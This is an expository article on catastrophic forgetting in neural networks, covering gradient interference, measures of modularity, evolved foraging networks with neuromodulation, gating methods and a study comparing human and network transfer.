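# Catastrophic interference and the emergence of modular structure in neural networks

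## What is catastrophic interference, and what would count as modular separation?

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of what an artificial neural network has learned on one task when it learns another. A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next, and the network stores what it learns in these weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The same weights usually serve many tasks, so a change that helps one task can harm another, an effect called interference. Forgetting is the resulting drop in performance, and researchers call it catastrophic when it is fast and nearly complete.

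McCloskey and Cohen exposed the problem in 1989 by teaching a small network the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, and then the 17 that add two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. Ratcliff found the same rapid forgetting in 1990 in networks of several sizes and types. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually.

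French attributed catastrophic interference to overlap between memories. A standard network spreads each memory over many of its hidden units (the units between input and output), so two memories share most of their units and weights. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) measured this overlap as the activation two patterns share. If four hidden units respond to one input with 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and to another with 0.2, 0.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.3, the average of the smaller value at each unit. He changed the training rule so that each input excited a few "sharpened" units strongly and the rest weakly. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. With ordinary training, it needed 330 cycles on average to relearn one of the eleven, compared with 53 when two units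 were sharpened. Sharpening four units barely helped (326 cycles).

These networks are tiny, but the argument has lasted, and so has French's caveat that reducing overlap can also reduce generalization. A look-up table, for example, has no overlap, so it never forgets in this way, but it also cannot generalize.

His measure is relearning time. This matters because a network that fails every question on the old task can sometimes relearn it very quickly, in which case much of the old learning was still in the weights. French's review adds that this is not true of all catastrophic forgetting.

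### Forgetting as a clash of gradients

Overlapping activity is a stand-in for the thing that does the damage, which is the change in the weights. The gradient of a task's loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training takes small steps against the gradient. Write **a** for the gradient of task A's loss, **b** for the gradient of task B's loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step on task B changes the weights by −η**b**. To first order, that changes the loss on task A by

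ΔL(A) ≈ −η (**a** · **b**)

where **a** · **b** is the inner product: multiply the two numbers for each weight, then add up the results. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, take the sign of this product as their definition. If it is positive, learning one example helps the other (transfer); if it is negative, learning one undoes some of the other (interference).

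Suppose there are two weights, η is 0.1 and **a** = (2, 1). If **b** = (1, 1), the inner product is 3 and A's loss falls by 0.3, although the step used only B's data. If **b** = (−1, 0.5), the product is −1.5 and A's loss rises by 0.15. If **b** = (1, −2), the product is zero and A's loss does not change, even though both weights do. Tasks can therefore avoid interfering with each other either by using different weights, as with the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 3), or by using the same weights in directions whose effects cancel. Some training methods enforce the second condition. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) removes the part of each update that lies along stored gradients of old tasks, which leaves only damage on the order of η².

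The account holds up fairly well when researchers vary the conflict between tasks directly. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varies the second task from a copy of the first to its exact opposite. When the tasks are identical, their gradients align and forgetting is absent or slightly negative. Forgetting is greatest when the tasks are opposites and their gradients point in opposite directions.

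Language models behave in broadly the same way. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, trained models on questions they had answered wrongly and tracked the questions they had answered correctly. They took the correct ones whose gradients opposed the new training and ranked them by how strongly. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the most strongly opposed third and 1.4% of the least opposed third. (The gap is not always so clean. For Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions it was 12.6% against 11.1%.)

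An inner product is a sum over weights, so Yang and colleagues could also count the weights that contributed to the harm, typically half to three quarters of the total. This count is weak evidence about whether the old and new knowledge are stored in separate places, because even a weight that matters to neither set of questions has a product with a sign and so may be counted. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was close to half, about what chance would produce, and the harm came from the conflicting weights having larger products.

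The formula gives roughly zero just when forgetting is about to start, because **a** is close to zero once a network has finished learning task A. As *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) points out, forgetting then depends on the curvature of A's loss around the weights learned for A and on how far training on B moves them.

A single unit with two inputs shows how the two effects combine. Its output is the weighted sum of its inputs, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A asks for an output of 2 when the input is (1, 1), and weights of (1, 1) achieve this exactly, so **a** = (0, 0). Task B asks for an output of 3 when the input is (1, 0). With η at 0.1, the first step on B moves the weights to (1.2, 1) and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.02, entirely because of curvature. After that step, **a** is (0.2, 0.2) and **b** is (−1.8, 0). Their dot product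 is −0.36, and each later step on B also raises A's loss through the first-order term. Once the unit has learned B, the weights are (3, 1), its output on task A is 4 instead of 2, and A's loss is 2.

Neither approximation reliably predicts forgetting over a long run in a large model, though the gradient explains why a given step does damage. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that in language models the curvature estimate usually overstates the damage from fine-tuning, and does so by more as the fine-tuning learning rate rises. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, built a first-order model of how small weight changes affect individual facts. Its predictions for small changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 or better, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed.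 In the smallest language model they studied, forgetting one fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had validated the first-order model.

### Tasks trained together and tasks trained in turn

Opposed gradients cause a different problem when a network trains on both tasks at once. A joint step moves the weights by −η(**a** + **b**), and A's loss changes by −η(**a** · **a** + **a** · **b**). The first term always lowers A's loss. With **a** = (2, 1) and **b** = (−1, 0.5) as before, A's loss falls by 0.35, where it would have fallen by 0.5 without B. Task B has the smaller gradient, and its loss rises by 0.025 on this step, but B's gradient stays in the sum and keeps pulling the weights back. The result is a compromise in which interference slows learning or somewhat worsens the final score on each task.

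When the tasks are trained one after another, the **a** · **a** term is absent. Training on B can then raise A's loss, by an amount that depends only on what B requires. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) likewise note in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a network trained on interleaved data from all tasks does not forget, because training optimizes its weights for all of them jointly.

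Much of the evidence on modules inside trained networks comes from joint training and may not carry over to sequential training. *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing, with a penalty meant to draw related units together. The experimenters then split the network in two along its connections and tested each half on its own task. Performance fell most when the network had learned the tasks in sequence. They guessed that a network that never performs both tasks at the same time is more likely to use the same units for both.

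Replay, the oldest remedy for forgetting, mixes data from earlier tasks into later training, so that sequential training becomes something like joint training. Robins introduced a method in 1995 for cases where the old data are gone. Random inputs are fed to the trained network, its outputs are recorded, and these input-output pairs are mixed into later training in place of the old data.

Other methods protect the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a penalty to the loss on the new task,

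(λ/2) Σ F (θ − θ*)²

summed over the weights, where θ* is a weight's value after the old task, F estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength. Each weight is in effect on a spring, and the springs are stiffest where the old task has most to lose.

Gating is any mechanism that uses the input or a task label to determine which part of a network is active or can learn. Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* describes an early related design, in which several small networks compete for training examples and so come to learn different ones.

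Training a language model raises the problem of sequential learning on a large scale because it happens in stages, each with its own data and objective. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text. They often follow this with mid-training on a more selective mix, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Each later stage updates the weights set by earlier ones.

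### Three things that people call modular

Structural modularity is a matter of wiring. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its parts have strong connections inside and weak connections to each other. The usual score for this is Q: the share of connection weight that falls inside groups, minus the share expected by chance given each unit's total connections. For a network with m links of equal strength,

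Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

summed over the groups, where e is the number of links inside a group and d is the total number of link-ends at its units.

Six units form two triangles joined by one link, for a total of 7 links. If each triangle is a group, it has 3 internal links, and its units have 2, 2 and 3 link-ends, so d is 7. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is about 0.357. If the two units on the joining link swap groups, Q drops to about −0.214. If all six units are linked to each other, splitting them into two groups of three gives a Q of −0.1. Putting all the units of any network into one group gives a Q of 0.

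In practice, researchers search for the split with the highest Q. Even random wiring usually has some split that scores above zero, so a value of Q means little without a comparison to random networks of the same size. Calculating Q also requires turning the neural network into a graph. The common choice is to use the size of each weight and drop its sign, but then two strong connections that cancel each other out still count as strong links.

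A network is functionally modular if removing one group of units impairs its performance on one task but not on the others, however the units are connected.

The third sense concerns directions in a layer's activity. The activity of a six-unit layer is six numbers, or a point in six-dimensional space. A task may use only some of the directions in that space, and those directions are its task subspace. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) restricts later weight changes to directions orthogonal to the activity that the first task produces. Multiplying that activity by such a change gives zero, so the layer's output on the first task stays the same even though both tasks still share every unit.

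Each of the three can occur without the other two. For example, the single unit from before can have only separate subspaces. If task B now uses the input (1, −1) with a target output of 1, training moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), and the output on task A stays at exactly 2. Removing either input still breaks both tasks, and the unit has only two links, so there is no grouping to find.

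A network can be modular in structure alone. For example, each of the two triangles could process one half of an image, with the two tasks differing only in how a final step combines the halves. Q would be high, but losing either triangle would ruin both tasks, and the activity inside the triangles would be the same whichever task was running.

A network can have functional separation alone. In one example, twenty inputs all connect to each of six hidden units. The first three hidden units connect to task A's output, and the other three connect to task B's. Both tasks use the same images. Removing the first three hidden units destroys task A and leaves task B untouched. But the hidden activity is identical in both tasks, so there are no separate subspaces, and splitting the network down the middle gives a Q of only about 0.02.

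Trained networks can also be modular in one sense but not another. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) compares a network with separate modules to a single shared one, and reports a regime in which the architecture barely affects how the network represents its tasks. The degree of separation can also vary between layers. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues used their penalty to train a network on two image tasks with very differently scrambled pixels, the network came to use largely separate weights for each task in the early layers and shared weights near the output.

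### Two claims, and why anyone wants them to be true

One claim is that modular networks forget less. This is true by construction if each parameter is trained on only one task, because, as Salatiello notes, training on another task then cannot interfere with it. It is still an open question how partial divisions, such as those in the evolved networks that steer a simulated foraging animal, affect forgetting, and what disadvantages dividing a network has.

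The other claim is that interference makes networks modular. On this view, a network free to take any structure will drift toward a divided one, because undivided networks keep losing what they learned. The idea has roots in work in evolutionary biology on modularly varying goals (schedules that switch between goals built from the same subproblems). It does not follow from the first claim, because a division might help a great deal even if nothing in training favors it. A network might also become modular for reasons unrelated to forgetting, such as a penalty on connections.

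The second claim also matters to interpretability researchers. If ordinary training divided a model into parts that interact little, a researcher could understand one part without tracing the whole model, and could change or remove it without much risk to the rest. Some alignment researchers hope, more specifically, that a system's goals might be in a separate part where people could inspect and correct them.

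How realistic this is depends on the kind of separation. A functional division makes removal safe. High structural modularity means that the connections form distinct groups, but it does not guarantee anything about what each group does. If the separation is between subspaces, there is no set of units to remove, so an intervention has to act on directions in the activity. Even a part with a clear function may not be used every time that function is needed. Salatiello cites work from 2020 that found subnetworks responsible for particular subtasks, but also found that the networks did not reuse them when the same rule came up in a new combination.

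## Do modular networks forget less?

The best-known evidence that partly divided networks forget less comes from simulated evolution. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved small networks that control a foraging animal. The animal has to learn which foods are poisonous and remember this through a season in which it learns about other foods. In half of the runs, selection also favored networks with few connections, which made them sparser and more modular. Those networks learned faster and forgot a smaller share of what they had learned.

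### Summer foods and winter foods

The animal lives for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Each season has its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous. The animal meets each of them once a day, in random order, and either eats it or ignores it. The foods stay the same from year to year, so an animal that still knows its summer foods at the end of winter makes no mistakes when summer returns. The simulation chooses again which foods are poisonous for every lifetime, so a network can't inherit knowledge of which foods to eat. An animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and one that eats all the nutritious food and no poison scores 1.

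Four of the network's ten inputs stand for the summer foods, four for the winter foods, and two signal reward (the animal has just eaten something nutritious) and punishment (it has just eaten poison). Three hidden layers of ten, four and two units lead to one output, and the animal eats when that output is above zero.

Gradient descent plays no part. During the animal's life, each weight that can learn changes by a local rule,

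Δw = η · m · x · y

where x and y are the activities of the units at the two ends of the connection and η is a fixed learning rate of 0.04. The factor m is a signal that the receiving unit gets from special modulatory units. With m fixed at 1, this is Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between units that are active together. A varying m makes it neuromodulation. If x is 1 and y is 0.5, an m of 0.8 raises the weight by 0.016, an m of −0.8 lowers it by the same amount, and an m of zero leaves it alone. A network could therefore learn about winter foods in one group of connections while m stays at zero in the group that stores the summer foods.

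An evolutionary algorithm produces the networks' wiring. Each run starts with a population of 400 random networks and lasts 20,000 generations. In each generation, the algorithm scores every network over four lifetimes and copies the better ones with mutations, which can add, remove or alter connections or switch units between ordinary and modulatory. The learnable weights start each lifetime at random values, so a network inherits a way of learning rather than learned weights.

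Ellefsen and colleagues ran this 100 times selecting for performance alone, and 100 times selecting for both performance and few connections. Both sets of runs rewarded remembering in the same way. The second method comes from *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), which found that a connection cost leads to modular networks. The cost counted toward selection with a probability of 0.75. When it always counted, the networks ended up worse than those without any cost.

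### What the connection cost changed

| Median result, or share of runs | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Connections, out of 150 possible | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity score Q | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Separate reward module | 4% | 31% |
| Performance with forced forgetting | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Performance without neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The experimenters looked for a separate reward module by splitting each network into the groups that gave the highest Q and checking whether the reward and punishment inputs fell into a different group from the food inputs. Across both arms, networks with this division scored 0.87 and the others 0.80. The Q of 0.25 is the median for connection-cost networks without the division, so those networks were also somewhat more modular than the performance-alone networks.

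A network can score higher by learning faster as well as by forgetting less, so Ellefsen and colleagues measured memory directly. They used only the best 50 runs from each group, because many performance-alone networks never learned one or both seasons, and a network with nothing to forget appears to have a perfect memory. They gave each network 50 days of winter and then 20 days of summer. The connection-cost networks retained more of what they had learned in winter and also learned the summer foods better.

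In ordinary lifetimes, the two arms did not differ significantly in how many times they lost complete knowledge of a season's foods. The connection-cost networks had learned more, so the same losses were a smaller share of what they knew. They were also ahead from the first day of the first summer, before there was anything to forget. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.94 therefore comes from better learning rather than less forgetting.

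The gap remained when the number of years, seasons and foods changed. It shrank when seasons were two or four times as long, as expected, because an animal that has to relearn its foods then has more days to use what it relearned.

### What the two controls rule out

In the forced-forgetting control, the experimenters evolved new networks and reset all learnable weights to random values at every change of season, so no network could gain anything from memory. Networks evolved with and without a connection cost both scored 0.91. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that a connection cost produces much better learners whether or not there is anything to remember.

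It would not have revealed a small difference in learning, though, because 0.91 is close to the most that an animal without memory can get. The animal has to eat a food to find out about it. If it eats everything on the first day of a season and makes no mistakes on the other four, it averages 0.9. (It can do slightly better by elimination, since two of the four foods are always safe.)

Forced forgetting raised the performance-alone arm from 0.78 to 0.91, so the memories those networks carried between seasons had lowered their scores. The risk of interference also seems to have kept evolution from finding good learners at all. The connection-cost arm fell from 0.94 to 0.91, so its networks benefited from their memories, but only by 0.03. An animal with perfect memory would make its first-day mistakes in two seasons out of six and score about 0.97. By this reckoning, most of the benefit of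 the connection cost came from avoiding damage from interference, and a smaller part came from recalling old foods.

The other control removed neuromodulation by fixing m at 1 everywhere. Performance dropped to 0.70 and 0.72, although Q was 0.26 in one arm and 0.33 in the other. This rules out modular wiring as a sufficient explanation, because modules were of almost no use without some control over where and when learning happens. The control can't show whether modules need neuromodulation to protect old knowledge, because these networks learned too little to forget much.

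### Sparsity, and inputs that were already separate

Ellefsen and colleagues varied the penalty on connections. The penalty removed more than half of the connections and also modestly raised the modularity score Q. Over all 200 runs, performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity, but more strongly with sparsity. They think that the penalty led to modularity, which then reduced forgetting, but they concede that sparsity itself might have reduced it.

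Sparsity, rather than modularity, could plausibly explain the reduced forgetting. A network with fewer connections has fewer routes through which learning in winter can disturb what the animal does in summer, whether or not the remaining connections form groups. Sparse random networks also tend to score higher on Q than dense ones, so part of the rise in Q may be a by-product of the pruning. A cleaner experiment would hold the number of connections fixed and select for Q.

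The separate inputs are a different kind of weakness. The learning rule multiplies each weight change by the activity of the sending unit, and the winter inputs are inactive all summer. The connections from these inputs to the first hidden layer, up to 40 of the 150 possible, therefore cannot change in summer, however the rest of the network is wired. Interference can begin only in the deeper layers. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) calls such inputs "split sensors" and notes that they bias learning toward one particular division of the task.

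Both arms had separate inputs for each task, so this can't explain the difference between them. It does limit how far the result generalizes, since an image classifier or a language model usually receives all its tasks through the same inputs. The 2015 paper lists shared inputs among the cases that still need testing.

### A module for each season

The original idea was that summer and winter knowledge would end up in different modules. The module that Ellefsen and colleagues actually found, in about a third of the connection-cost runs, separated reward from food. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, objected that the 2015 networks had no functional module for either season and that the main hypothesis was therefore still untested. (Clune is an author of both papers.)

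Velez and Clune changed the task so that the animal meets the same eight foods in both seasons. Both seasons now use the same three inputs, which describe each food as a pattern of 1s and −1s. In each season, one of these inputs, chosen at random, determines whether a food is safe. Each season has its own outputs and feedback inputs. Velez and Clune added the separate outputs and lowered the learning rate to make it easier for ordinary networks to become modular.

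Their main innovation was a learning signal that spreads through space, modeled on chemicals that diffuse through brain tissue. Every unit has a position on a plane. In summer, a source on the far left of the network emits a signal of 1 when the animal has eaten nutritious food and −1 when it has eaten poison. A source on the far right does the same in winter. The signal replaces m in the learning rule. It weakens with distance from its source and is zero beyond a distance of 1.5.

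The two sources are six units apart, so no unit is within reach of both and no connection can learn in both seasons. This separation comes very close to preventing forgetting by construction. Evolution still has to connect each region to the right output and keep the summer output from depending on units that learn in winter.

Velez and Clune ran evolution 50 times in each of four arms: with and without diffusion, and with and without a connection cost. To find functional modules, they let each network learn, froze its weights, and recorded the activity of every unit as the network met the foods again. They then worked backward from the summer output:

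1. They tried every combination of removing the connections that feed into the output. A unit with 12 incoming connections has 4,096 combinations.
2. They kept the smallest set of connections that still reproduced the recorded activity to within a tolerance.
3. They moved to the units at the other end of those connections and repeated the procedure until they reached the inputs.

The connections that survived formed the summer subnetwork. The same search from the winter output gave the winter subnetwork, and connections in both counted as shared. Velez and Clune used the largest tolerance at which the pruned network still scored as well as the original. When they cut single connections as a check, cutting a summer-only connection harmed only summer performance, and cutting a shared one harmed performance in both seasons.

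Diffusion nearly eliminated forgetting. At the end of every season, Velez and Clune switched learning off and tested each network on both seasons' rules. Each network went through 80 lifetimes of six seasons. It could pass both tests by skill at the end of every season except the first summer, when it had not yet encountered winter, which makes 400 possible passes. With diffusion, the median network passed both tests 395 times without a connection cost and 381 times with one. Without diffusion, the median was 84 whether or not there was a connection cost, and these passes were due to luck. The two seasons happened to have the same rule in 14 of the 80 lifetimes, so a network that had learned one rule passed both tests at the end of all six seasons, giving 14 × 6 = 84 passes.

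Another measure was the share of a network's known rules that it had already known one season earlier. The median was 91.8% with diffusion and 29.6% without, close to the scores for perfect memory and no memory. Winter is new in the second season, so if one counts from there, a network with perfect memory would score about 91.8%. A network with no memory would score about 29.8% because of the 14 lucky lifetimes.

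Good and bad networks look much alike when drawn with all their connections. After pruning, the best ones usually have two separate paths, one from each season's deciding input to that season's output. When both seasons have the same deciding input, the paths may share a first connection and then fork. The worst networks have tangled paths, or an output that no longer connects to the input it needs. A few networks without diffusion also had well-separated paths, and they too remembered well. This suggests that the separation matters more than the diffusing signal that usually produced it, but the evidence is a correlation and comes from only a handful of networks.

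The connection cost gave no advantage in this experiment. Velez and Clune suggest that their task is easier than the 2015 one, so networks do well enough without the cost. That may explain the scores during life, because a network that relearns quickly loses little, but it does not explain the memory results. Networks without diffusion forgot everything, with or without the connection cost, and so had much room to improve. The weight changes point to another possibility. Without diffusion or a connection cost, every season changed all the connections that mattered. With the cost but no diffusion, each season changed mainly the connections that the two tasks shared. A single path for both seasons has a lower connection cost than two separate paths, so the cost may sometimes encourage the sharing that causes interference.

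The experimenters also did much of the work of dividing the network themselves. They fixed the number of sources, put them at opposite ends of the network and tied each to one season's feedback. They said they wanted to test diffusion where it was most likely to help. In preliminary runs they let evolution place and wire the sources, but this proved difficult because some sources received stray connections, so that learning no longer depended on the season, and others sat too close together to keep learning local. The 2017 experiment is thus good evidence that a functional module for each task prevents forgetting, although this was nearly certain once no connection could learn in both seasons. It provides much less evidence about how a network might develop such modules without help.

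### Rewarding memory did not produce the modules

The performance-alone arm of the 2015 experiment suggests that interference is not enough to make networks modular. In both arms, an animal that kept its summer knowledge through the winter scored higher and tended to leave more offspring. If that reward were enough to produce modules, the performance-alone arm should have become about as modular as the arm that also penalized connections. After 20,000 generations in each of 100 runs, it had a lower Q, more than twice as many connections, and a separate reward module in only 4% of runs.

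Populations selected for performance alone had much to gain from finding a network that scores 0.94. Such networks exist within the same layers and are open to the same mutations, so a population that found one would have kept it, but the typical population never did. A plausible reason is that a tangled network becomes modular by losing many connections in small steps, most of which don't improve performance on their own. A connection cost rewards each step immediately. Velez and Clune make a related point about ordinary neuromodulation, which needs many separate mutations before a whole group of connections learns together.

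The modules in the connection-cost arm don't look like a response to forgetting either. In the runs without neuromodulation, the networks learned too little to forget much, but the connection cost still raised Q from 0.26 to 0.33.

Results from ordinary networks in the 2017 experiment support the same conclusion. Although these networks were rewarded for remembering and had separate outputs, separate feedback and a learning rate chosen to help them divide into modules, the median network retained nothing from one season to the next. However, the pressure to remember was probably weaker because relearning was easy.

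Interference may still affect structure, since the performance-alone networks might have been even less modular without it. The forced-forgetting runs could test this, because those networks never had to protect old knowledge. If interference favors modules, performance-alone networks should have a higher Q in the normal runs than in the forced-forgetting runs. Ellefsen and colleagues compared the performance of these two groups, and comparing their Q would test the second claim directly.

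External memory is another way, besides modules, to succeed at the food task. Velez and Clune mention earlier work on evolved networks that can write to such a memory and read from it later. A few of these networks completely avoided forgetting, but most runs did not produce a perfect solution.

### Harder tasks

The 2017 experiment included two arms without diffusion, which are the closest thing to a replication of the 2015 result. The benefit of a connection cost did not reappear in them. But Velez and Clune had changed the inputs, outputs, layers and learning rate, and they caution against comparing the two sets of networks directly.

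Early (2019), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting When Evolving Neural Networks*, tested a connection cost on four control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, driving a car up a mountain and tracking falling circles. Evolution alone set the weights, with no learning during a network's lifetime. The population spent 40 generations on each task before moving to the next, so forgetting happened over generations. Early compared ordinary evolution with three alternatives. The first penalized the number of connections in every fifth generation. The second, called weight protection, penalized changes to the weights of the best network from the previous task, much as Kirkpatrick and colleagues do in gradient descent, and put a smaller penalty on new connections. The third combined both methods.

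| Mean of 30 runs, after all four tasks | First task | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolution | 0.151 | 0.651 |
| Connection cost | 0.130 | 0.647 |
| Weight protection | 0.294 | 0.684 |
| Both | 0.415 | 0.734 |

In Early's experiment, the connection cost had no effect on its own but helped noticeably once something else protected old weights. Modular wiring was also of little use by itself in the 2015 runs without neuromodulation. Early's result is mild evidence against the idea that sparsity alone prevents forgetting. But his experiment selected networks only on the current task, so unlike in 2015, networks in the connection-cost arm were not rewarded for remembering. Early calls this arm "modularity" but gives no modularity scores, so his networks may have been sparse without being modular.

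Clune and others later scaled up the other half of the idea, the control over where learning happens, without using evolution or connection costs. *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) uses two networks that receive the same image. One classifies it, and the other is a gate that multiplies each feature entering the classifier's last layer by a number between 0 and 1. A feature multiplied by a number near 0 has little influence on the answer, and the weights attached to it hardly change.

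They trained this system directly to avoid forgetting. In each round, the classifier took 20 learning steps on one handwritten character. An outer training loop then adjusted the gate and the classifier's starting weights to reduce errors on that character and on a random sample of others. In the test, the system learned 600 unfamiliar characters one after another, from 15 images each, while only the classifier's last layer could change. It then recognized 63.8% of new images of those characters.

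The gated system reached 71% accuracy when the same images came in shuffled order, which avoids the problem of forgetting, so it lost about a tenth of its accuracy when learning in sequence. An earlier method with the same kind of outer training but no gate reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when it too changed only its last layer. That better version lost about 27% of its accuracy to sequential learning. The gate clearly helped, but comparing it with the 18.2% result exaggerates how much.

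Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling learning is not enough, because tasks can also interfere while a network is producing its answer. Even if chess and cycling occupy separate parts of a network, and learning one never alters the other, both will go badly if the two parts drive the muscles at the same time. Their gate therefore acts on the network's activity, and through it on learning.

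Sparse activity can't fully explain their results. Gating reduced the share of features active for a given image from about 53% to 5.9%, but the earlier method without a gate forgot more, even though only 3.89% of its features were active. (This comparison doesn't test whether sparse connections explain the 2015 result.) A simple classifier given only the gate's output identified 70.9% of images, compared with 24.3% for a gate with random weights, so the gate does treat different characters differently. But the sets of features it selects can overlap, and they didn't remove a set to see which characters the network then recognized less well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that gating reduces forgetting than that modules do.

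Designers can also build modules into a network by hand. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), a network of separate expert modules retained its knowledge of old handwritten digits, while one dense network fell to 20–30% accuracy. A dense network trained with a different loss also retained the old digits in some settings. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found that built-in task modules mattered much more in networks that began with small weights than in those that began with large ones, where they made little difference.

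## When does separation cost more than it saves?

When two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. Giving each task its own weights removes this benefit.

Over a whole course of training, transfer usually means the head start an old task gives a new one. A network gets that head start by reusing what it has already learned, but this reuse can also make it worse at the old task.

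### One plane or two

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave 305 people and 305 small networks the same tasks to measure both effects at once. In task A, they learned where six fictional plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter position was its summer position rotated by a fixed angle, such as 120° clockwise. Task B used six new plants, and its angle was the same as task A's for one group (Same), 30° different for another (Near) and 180° different for a third (Far). Everyone then went back to the task A plants, with feedback on summer positions only. Nobody told the participants that the task had changed.

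Each network trained on the same sequence of plants as one of the people, repeated 100 times. The networks were linear, with one input per plant, 50 hidden units, and four outputs for the coordinates of the two positions. Each input was active only when its plant appeared, so training on task B could not change the connections from task A's inputs. All the interference therefore had to come from changes to the connections between the hidden units and the outputs, which all the plants shared.

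Holton and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 − (error/180°), so guessing scores 0.5 on average. They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last showing of task A's plants to the first showing of task B's, and interference as the estimated share of retest answers that followed task B's rule.

The Near networks learned task B quickly, but then applied B's rule to all of A's plants. The Far networks learned B more slowly and went back to A's rule without interference. The activity of the hidden units explains the difference. After task A, its six plants occupy a plane in the hidden layer, and the output connections turn each point in that plane into a pair of positions separated by A's angle. If B's plants use the same plane, those connections must now produce B's angle for every point in it, including the points for A's plants. The angle between the two tasks' planes was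 0° in the Near networks and 90° in the Far networks, where the hidden activity took up twice as many dimensions as before.

A 180° change makes the two sets of correct answers in this task orthogonal, although it sounds like the greatest possible conflict. Let **u** be a summer position in task A and **v** one in task B, both as unit vectors, and let R be a rotation by task A's angle. The correct pairs of summer and winter positions are then (**u**, R**u**) in task A and (**v**, −R**v**) in task B. Their inner product is **u** · **v** − R**u** · R**v**, which is zero because rotating both vectors leaves their product unchanged. A 30° change leaves the two planes of correct answers only 15° apart.

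This also explains why the Far networks were slow. The errors on B's plants cancel out, over summer and winter, in the plane already in use, so the network has to grow a new plane from its tiny starting weights. Its loss stays on a plateau while it does so. (In the resistor networks described earlier, opposite tasks caused the most forgetting, but there the second task reversed the first one completely.)

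Ordinary training produced separation between subspaces in these networks, which had no modules. The two planes can involve the same 50 units.

People showed the same pattern in a weaker form. At the start of task B, accuracy dropped by about 0.18 more in the Far group than in the Near group. At retest, the share of answers that B's rule accounted for was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group. For this comparison, Holton and colleagues excluded 28 people who had never learned B's rule. Both results held in the original sample and in a replication.

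### Lumpers and splitters

Of the 80 people in the Near group, 38 used B's rule when they returned to A's plants, and 42 went back to A's rule. Holton and colleagues call the first lumpers and the second splitters, after Charles Darwin's names for taxonomists who merge species and those who divide them.

They could produce a similar split in networks by changing only the size of the starting weights between the inputs and the hidden units. When these weights have a standard deviation of 0.001, the network is in the rich regime and builds the shared plane described above. When the standard deviation is 2, the network is in the lazy regime, where each plant starts with its own large random pattern of hidden activity and training mostly adjusts the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Two random patterns over 50 units typically have a cosine of only about 0.14, so correcting the answer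 for one plant barely affects the answer for another.

| Near condition | Lumpers | Rich networks | Splitters | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer positions in task A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The rich networks' drop of 0.17 matches the drop expected if they applied the old rule unchanged to the new plants (30/180, or 0.167). At retest they followed task B's rule completely. The lazy networks scored only 0.20 for interference, but they had barely learned a rule to overwrite. They performed near chance at the start of task B, and little better than chance on the task A plant whose winter position they had to infer.

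Lazy learning therefore separates more than is necessary, because it keeps apart the plants within a task as well as the tasks themselves. A network with one module per task could keep A and B apart and still learn a single rule for all of A's plants. Holton and colleagues also simulated modules, replay and the penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Splitters also generalized poorly within task A, so none of these simulations matched them as well as the lazy networks did.

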